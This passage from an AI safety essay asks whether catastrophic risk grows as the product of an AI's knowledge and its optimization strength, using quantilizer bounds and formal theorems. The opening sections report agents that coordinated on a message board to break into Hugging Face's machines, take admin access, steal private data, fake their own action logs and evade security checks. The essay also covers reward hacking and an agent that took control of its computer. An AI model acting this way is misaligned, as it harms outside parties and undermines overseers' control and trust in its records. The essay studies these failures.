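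Even with generous allowance for errors, the 66 agents that were interested in wider infrastructure or credentials fit Omohundro's and Bostrom's predictions well, because they had a task about one program and looked for resources that would help with many tasks. Drexler argues that a bounded task makes such subgoals wasteful. The bounded task did not protect Hugging Face, but Drexler's conditions didn't hold, since the agents had large budgets and apparently nothing in their score penalized using other people's computers. Carlsmith's test, whether an agent has enough time to gain power and then use it, gives a clearer reason for worry, because several days was plenty.

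Other behavior fits the predictions less well. Some agents risked or gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that could help only the others, which is strange for an agent that cares only about its own task. METR quotes agents that reasoned about fairness to their peers and the good of the collective. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and that training may have carried over to the message board. The agents may also have imitated human loyalty or treated a message from a coordinator as an instruction.

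According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's machines, gained administrator-level access to parts of its systems, and downloaded private code and data. When Hugging Face shut them out on July 13, they still had no general way past the scorer. Many of the most important agents had stopped suddenly the day before, for reasons METR couldn't determine, so nobody knows how far they would have got. The two companies could replace credentials and rebuild machines, so the incident fell well short of a strategy that people could not reverse.

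Nearly all the deception the investigators found was aimed at software. At least 20% of the agents in METR's records showed an interest in altering the record of their own actions, and about 7% successfully faked some entries, always in small tests. The agents also often reasoned about getting past automatic security checks. The investigators searched for attempts to fool people and found only a few weak cases, such as harmless-sounding descriptions on malicious files, although they can't rule out that they missed better ones. The agents treated oversight somewhat like a mechanism with inputs and a threshold. Few seem to have planned for a person reading their reasoning, where they described what they were doing quite openly.

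The agents also recognized that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner, calling it manipulative. Almost none of the others changed course, and METR found no agent that tried to alert a human. Any knowledge of ethics these models had from their training text rarely affected which plan they followed.

It makes sense to count these hundreds of agents as a single system because messages on the board affected which plans other agents chose. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined it. One agent with a large remaining budget sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and others specialized. Together they reached intermediate results that METR thinks no single agent of similar ability could have reached, even on a long run. This gain came from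 the number of agents and their communication, while what each copy had learned in training stayed the same.

### Comparisons inside the incident

The incident was not an experiment, but it contains several comparisons in which one thing changed more than the rest.

About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the research model as comparable in scale to Sol. If similar scale means similar knowledge, the main difference was in training, since OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The 95% share doesn't show whether this training made agents more likely to join, because neither OpenAI nor METR gives the number of runs for each model. If 19 out of 20 runs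 had used the research model, we would expect the same share even if the two models were equally prone to join. Some agents running on Sol also got into Hugging Face's systems, so the extra training wasn't necessary for taking part.

A second comparison follows one model through training. OpenAI used software to review the model's reasoning during part of a training run and found that the model probed systems outside its task at an increasing rate. In one case, an agent had to make a post on a website show a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent took full control of the computer it was running on to change the time, and training rewarded it. Serious cases of unauthorized communication between agents also rose sharply, while the overall rate of such communication stayed about the same. This is direct evidence that optimization can strengthen out-of-bounds behavior.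 However, the model learned these tricks on broken tasks, where the intended tools failed, and a run without such failures might have taught it something else.

A third difference was how long the agents ran. OpenAI gave agents different amounts of reasoning, and those with more were more likely to use the message board. We can't tell how much of this is due to better search and how much to extra time. An agent with a 2% chance per hour of stumbling on the board would have an 18% chance of finding it within 10 hours and a 64% chance within 50, even if it never thought any harder.

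The biggest contrasts came from factors other than knowledge and optimization. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model has ever solved. These 22% of tasks made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one. The same models with the same training behaved very differently depending on whether honest work could succeed. Carlsmith's incentive conditions predict this, because a rogue option only has to beat the best ordinary one, and an impossible task makes the ordinary option worthless. Agents with impossible tasks presumably also ran for longer, which gave them more opportunities to find the board.

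Instructions also affected behavior. When OpenAI repeated the tests with the software and standing instructions from its commercial products, the tendency to break into outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold. The company calls these experiments preliminary and has an interest in the result, but the direction of the effect is plausible. In the study of specification gaming, Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use a particular trick, and cheating fell for every model except one whose rate was already low. Telling models that they could skip the task with the missing file brought cheating on that task below 3% for every model except Grok, which cheated 7% of the time. Similar permission reduced cheating much less in the programming settings.

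The incident shows that broad knowledge and strong optimization together can produce resource-seeking from a narrow task, given enough time, an impossible assignment and a way to communicate. It neither refutes nor confirms the joint-necessity claim, because every agent involved had both factors and OpenAI tested no comparable group of agents with one missing.

### Factors that rise together

Any comparison between generations of AI models has similar problems. A new model has usually been trained on more text and with more reinforcement learning than the last one, and its developers give it more tools and more time. Suppose three generations in a row misbehave 2%, 6% and 18% of the time. Knowledge alone could explain the increase, and so could optimization alone, because both went up each time.

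Ngo and colleagues describe questions that test whether a model knows facts about its own design and training. Early tests were inconclusive, but a 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 85% of the questions correctly. Such knowledge helps a model work out who is checking it and how. But GPT-4 was also better than earlier models at almost everything else, so a change in its behavior could have come from any of these improvements.

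In some older designs, researchers could have varied the world model and the optimization separately. Ngo and colleagues use the example of PlaNet, an agent with separate learned models for describing its current situation, predicting what its actions will do, and predicting reward. It plans by generating many sequences of actions, predicting where each leads, and refining the most promising. Researchers could improve its predictions without changing the number of sequences, or increase the number of sequences without changing its predictions. Ngo and colleagues point out that better predictions would probably cause fewer blunders, but could also help the agent pursue the wrong goal more competently if the reward model were wrong. In a language model, one network does all of these jobs, and nobody knows how to enlarge its world model without changing its search.

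The nearest practical substitute would be to train four models. Two would learn from ordinary text and two from text with most of the material about computers, oversight and institutions removed. One model in each pair would then get a lot of reinforcement learning and the other a little, and all four would attempt the same long tasks with the same tools. O'Brien and colleagues have shown how to do the filtering, and the comparison of the four pairs of reasoning models could guide how to compare the training.

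Even that experiment would not fully separate the factors, because reinforcement learning teaches facts as well as skills. After thousands of tasks, a model has learned what graders look for, which tools tend to be broken and what happens when it tries something forbidden. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues noticed that models with this training more often mentioned that they could score highly without knowing the task. The researchers couldn't tell whether the earlier models had missed this or had noticed it without saying so.

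## Whether risk grows as the product of the two

The four models in that experiment would combine little or much knowledge with little or much optimization. If Aguirre is right that danger grows by degrees, risk should rise from the model with little of both to the model with much of both. A simple formula with this property makes risk proportional to breadth of knowledge times optimization strength.

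Multiplying breadth of knowledge by optimization strength requires a unit for each, and there is no agreed unit for breadth. Optimization strength can be measured in bits, but a formula could use either the number of bits or the inverse of the fraction of options that do at least as well as the one chosen. Going from 10 to 20 bits would double the risk in the first case and raise it about a thousandfold in the second.

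At least two parts of the claim make sense without units. One is that risk is zero when either factor is zero. The other is that raising one factor adds more risk when the other is high. An invented table shows how the second part works:

| | Weak optimization | Strong optimization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow knowledge | 0.1% | 1% |
| Broad knowledge | 1% | 10% |

Stronger optimization adds 0.9 percentage points of risk when knowledge is narrow and 9 points when it is broad. One researcher might score narrow and broad knowledge as 1 and 10, and another as 3 and 4, but as long as they agree on which system knows more, they put the same systems in the same cells and get the same differences. Stronger optimization therefore still adds more risk when knowledge is broad under any rescaling of the factors that keeps their order.

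The claim does not hold on every scale for measuring risk. Stronger optimization multiplies the risk by ten in both rows, so the logarithm of the risk rises by the same amount in each. Percentage points are the better scale here, because ten times as many points means ten times as many expected catastrophes. The claim must also fail once the risk gets large. If raising either factor alone took the risk from 20% to 60%, raising the other as well could add at most another 40 points, which is no more than it would add alone.

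### A bound that multiplies

The nearest formal result is about quantilizers, which Jessica Taylor introduced in a 2016 paper. A quantilizer starts with a base distribution, which gives each option a probability, such as the chance that a person would choose it. It ranks the options by expected utility, keeps only the top fraction q of the distribution, and samples an option from that fraction.

The probabilities of the remaining options add up to q, and they have to add up to 1 again, so each grows by a factor of 1/q. The discarded options have a probability of zero. If a catastrophic option has a base probability of p, then:

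P(catastrophic option) ≤ p/q

Carey (2019) proves in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that this also holds for an option on the cutoff, which keeps only part of its base probability. With several catastrophic options, p is the sum of their base probabilities. Suppose one of 1,000 equally likely plans is catastrophic and q is 10%. The quantilizer chooses among the top 100 plans, so it picks the catastrophic one 1% of the time if that plan is among them and never if it isn't.

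Sampling from the top 1/1,024 of the distribution takes 10 bits of optimization, so the bound is p times 2 to the power of the number of bits:

| Base probability p | 0 bits | 10 bits | 20 bits | 30 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One in a million | 0.0001% | 0.1% | No useful bound | No useful bound |
| One in a billion | 0.0000001% | 0.0001% | 0.1% | No useful bound |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

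If p is one in a million and there are 20 bits of optimization, the bound p/q is about 1.05, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1. If p is 0, the bound is 0 however strong the optimization.

The bound fits most of the product claim. An extra bit raises it more when p is high, and the risk is zero when p is zero. But with zero bits the bound is p, not zero, because a system that samples from the base distribution will sometimes pick the catastrophic option. Requiring a catastrophic strategy to be a means to a goal would exclude these cases and make the risk zero by definition, but the harm would be the same.

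The bound is also only an upper limit, so the same p and q can go with very different risks, depending on the system's goal. If the catastrophic plan ranks in the bottom half by the system's criterion, selecting from the top half removes it, and stronger optimization lowers the risk, as Drexler expects. If the plan ranks first, the risk rises to certainty as q shrinks to p.

Taylor also bounded a quantilizer's expected cost. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a blog post announcing the work, sampling from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of sampling from the base distribution, and sampling from the top 1% has at most 100 times. Carey explains that this guarantee depends on a limit to how much good the system's actions can do in ways that its criterion leaves out. Without that limit, a base distribution could have an acceptable average because wonderful outcomes offset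 terrible ones, and the quantilizer might keep only the terrible ones.

Taylor found that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and long tasks raise a similar problem. Suppose a takeover needs three steps, each with a base probability of one in a thousand, so p is one in a billion for the whole plan. A system that applies 10 bits of selection to the whole plan can raise p to at most about one in a million. If it applies 10 bits to each step, the total is 30 bits, and each step could become almost certain. So an AI agent that selects only moderately at each step may select very strongly over hundreds of steps.

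Carey tested quantilizers in three simple simulated environments, giving each system a flawed score. In one, a simulated robot was meant to hop forward but was scored on how far it leaned forward. A system trained to maximize that score leaned over and fell. Systems that maximized the flawed score did badly by the true measure in all three environments. The quantilizer that sampled from the top 1% clearly beat plain imitation of human players on the hopping task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two. All the systems had very narrow knowledge, so the experiments cover only the top row of the two-by-two table.

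### How well the base probability represents breadth

The bound is a claim about knowledge and optimization only if p measures breadth, which it does roughly at best. A chess engine has a p of zero for deceiving its operator because it doesn't represent operators. But p can also be zero for a system that knows the plan and lacks the reach to carry it out. And p can be tiny in a system that has both, like Carlsmith's typical employee, who knows what embezzlement is and would reject the idea at once.

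More knowledge can even lower p, which is how often a system would come up with a catastrophic option before any further selection. A system that learns many harmless ways to do its job may choose the harmful one less often. Extra stories about well-behaved AI had this effect on one of Tice and colleagues' models. The value of p depends on the system's knowledge, reach and habits together.

Researchers can look for p directly in language models, because a model's ordinary output can serve as the base distribution. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* notes that a natural way to build a quantilizer is to sample from a generative model under a suitable condition, such as a request for an unusually good answer. A related method, best-of-n sampling, draws n answers from a model and returns the highest-scoring one. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that best-of-n can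 return only answers the base model produced, so its chance of finding a rare exploit depends on the exploit's base probability and the number of draws. If that probability is one in a million, 1,000 draws have about a 0.1% chance of including the exploit, and a million draws have about a 63% chance.

Rare behavior is easy to miss with few samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports an experiment with 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most predictable answer to each request, 1.6% of the answers were harmful. With 10,000 samples per request, 74% of the requests got at least one harmful answer. Answering a harmful request is far from a catastrophic strategy, but the experiment shows that a behavior that looks absent can have a small positive probability.

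*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that nobody can in general calculate the exact probability of harmful output, because there are too many possible texts. Testing can only put an upper limit on it. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful output, we can be 95% confident that p is below about 0.03%. After 10 bits of selection, the risk could still be as high as about 31%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% would take about three million clean samples, each a complete plan rather than a single answer.

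Imitating trustworthy people doesn't guarantee a p of zero either. A learned imitation has to extrapolate to situations its teachers never faced, so it may give some probability to things they would never do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) shows that a system can stay close to such an imitation and still end up far from the trusted behavior. Even Bengio and colleagues argue only that dangerous predictors are unlikely. They call a predictor dangerous if its chance of causing harm with its guardrail in place exceeds a set threshold, so a predictor below the threshold may still carry some risk.

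Given these results, the claim that risk is zero at zero breadth holds mainly for systems like chess engines, whose options exclude the harmful plan. For a system that writes text, p is probably never exactly zero, and its size relative to q matters more.

### Goals that leave things out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, also prove a result about strong optimization, but their model contains no probabilities. They describe the world by several attributes that people value, such as a website's revenue and the well-being of its users. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so increasing one eventually reduces another. People give a robot a goal that includes only some of the attributes, and the robot keeps improving its score until it gets as close as possible to the maximum.

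If the world settles into a final state, every attribute omitted from the robot's objective ends up at its minimum. Otherwise the robot could lower that attribute a little further to raise one that the objective includes.

Their example of a recommender system shows how this can hurt. The system has four attributes: ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. People's utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7 (these values are invented), for a total utility of 16. The robot's goal covers only revenue and engagement. As it shifts resources toward them, utility rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, then falls to about 14.1, when revenue and engagement are about 7.07 and the others are zero.

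Their main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of utility, the possible states that are at least that good must form a compact set, which here means, roughly, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, fully optimizing an incomplete goal will bring people's utility down to any given level or below it, however low that level is. Without the compactness condition, this guarantee fails for at least some incomplete goals.

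In this model, optimization does harm only if the robot can change what the goal omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the robot must leave the omitted attributes unchanged, people can give it a goal that benefits them whenever its score rises. The two factors interact, as in the product claim, but the second is what the robot can change, since the model doesn't include what it knows. Like Omohundro's AI systems, the robot takes resources that people value, but nobody in the model resists, so the theorem doesn't cover deception or avoiding correction.

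The recommender example also shows that more optimization can help before it hurts. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes the same pattern in language models. Early in training, a high score from an automatic evaluator correlates with real quality. Strong optimization then pushes the model toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's own training data, where its scores are less reliable. If risk falls before it rises, even the order of the cells in the two-by-two table depends on which levels of optimization we compare.

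### Whether the factors are independent

The two-by-two table is based on the assumption that one factor can be raised without changing the other. If strong optimization always came with broad knowledge, the cell for a strong optimizer with narrow knowledge would be empty, and nobody could measure the risk there.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a result of this kind. Their agent receives goals that are either a sequence of steps or a choice between several such sequences. The number of steps is the goal's depth. On every goal up to some depth n, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose its actions at random.

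Under these conditions, an observer can work out the environment's probabilities just from the agent's choices. Suppose a door opens with some unknown probability P each time the agent pushes it. The agent can satisfy its goal in two ways. It can press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 100 pushes, or press a blue button and have it open more than k times. A competent agent presses the button that goes with the likelier result. If it switches from blue to red when k reaches about 30, the door must open about 30% of the time. The error in such an estimate is at most:

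√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For an event with a probability of 50% and an agent that succeeds at least half as often as the best possible one, the error in the probability recovered from the agent is at most 10 percentage points at a goal depth of 101 and 1 point at a depth of 10,001. Even an agent that often fails must therefore contain an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. In an experiment with 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered a fairly accurate model from agents that failed completely at some goals.

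*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. The extended theorem also requires the agent to handle far fewer goals than the original did. Randomizing therefore doesn't let a capable agent avoid learning about its environment.

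The theorem supports the knowledge premise for agents that can pursue many long goals in a world of people and institutions. Such an agent must contain information about how those people and institutions respond. But several gaps remain between this and the joint-necessity claim:

- The model covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. A program that could reach any chess position on request would have to contain a model of chess, but not of its operators.
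- The agent needs to be good at many goals, while a catastrophe might take only one. A specialist in a single harmful plan is outside the theorem.
- Agents whose goals end with the next step need no model at all, as Richens and colleagues prove separately.
- Imperfect agents, or agents with limited depth, can be badly wrong about very unlikely events, and the steps of a takeover may be just such events.
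- The information is in the agent's choices, but the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses it to plan.

A good world model also makes optimization easier to achieve. Richens and colleagues note that an accurate world model is enough to find good policies for any well-defined objective, without more experience of the environment. A predictor therefore needs only a search procedure to become an optimizer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that one such procedure, best-of-n sampling, needs no extra training and works with almost any model.

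A searching system can also gain knowledge if its actions include reading or running experiments, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did by reading the ExploitGym paper. Researchers are also deliberately building systems that combine world models and optimization. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes world models as a way for agents to learn how the world works and use that knowledge to guide their actions. It notes that the distinction between predicting the world and generating actions is less clear in recent systems.

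A system can therefore have a broad world model and weak optimization, or the reverse, but it may not stay that way for long. This helps explain why the two tend to rise together from one generation of AI models to the next, but it doesn't refute the claim that risk grows as their product.

### Other ways risk could depend on both

Several formulas give the same or nearly the same risk when both factors are low and when both are high, but differ elsewhere. This table uses invented numbers, chosen so that every formula gives a risk of 10% when both factors are high.

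| Form | Both low | Only knowledge high | Only optimization high | Both high |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Product | 0.1% | 1% | 1% | 10% |
| Sum | 0.1% | 5.05% | 5.05% | 10% |
| Threshold on both | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| Limit set by the weaker factor | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 10% |

If risk is the sum of the two factors, raising one adds the same amount of risk whatever the level of the other, so a system with only one of them is still dangerous. This fits the view that either factor is enough. A threshold model, in which there is no risk until both factors pass some level, is the strictest version of the claim that both are necessary. If the weaker factor limits risk, raising the other adds nothing, just as extra left gloves are useless without more right ones. Breadth and optimization have no common unit, so "weaker" can only mean the factor that currently limits the risk.

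In every row except the sum, raising one factor adds more risk when the other is high. Finding that pattern in an experiment would therefore count against the sum but wouldn't establish the product. Under a strict product, a given increase in optimization would also multiply the risk by the same ratio at every level of knowledge. The claim that both factors are necessary doesn't require that constant ratio.

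There is some reason to expect thresholds. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, mentions the intuition that a system needs more "optimization pressure" to discover how to game its reward than to discover the behavior its developers wanted. *Embedded Agency* (2019) makes a similar point about Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good guide once someone selects for it. It distinguishes four ways this can happen and suggests that they tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization. The last involves adversaries, including ones that a system's own optimization produces, and those appear only once the optimization is powerful enough. Neither work gives the level of optimization required.

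Distinguishing these forms would take at least three levels of each factor. Suppose we label the levels 1, 3 and 10 and calibrate each formula to give a 10% risk when both factors are at 10. With both at 3, the product gives 0.9%, and a rule that depends only on the weaker factor can give the same. If we raise one factor to 10, the product gives 3% and the weaker-factor rule still gives 0.9%. A rule that requires both factors to pass a threshold between 3 and 10 gives zero in both cases. So the most useful data would come from systems that are much stronger in one factor than the other, which developers have the least reason to build.

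Researchers would need to record attempts as well as successes, since a system that tries a harmful plan and fails differs from one that never tries. They would also need many runs. If the true risk is 0.1%, about 3,000 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing even one case, and a nine-cell table with 10,000 runs per cell would take 90,000. Each existing study that varies one factor covers roughly one row or column of such a table, so these studies can't show how the effect of one factor depends on the other.

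Researchers would also have to report results task by task. If every task has a sharp threshold but the thresholds differ, the average over many tasks rises smoothly and looks like a product of the two factors. But a company that runs only one of those tasks would see no misbehavior until its system crossed that task's threshold.
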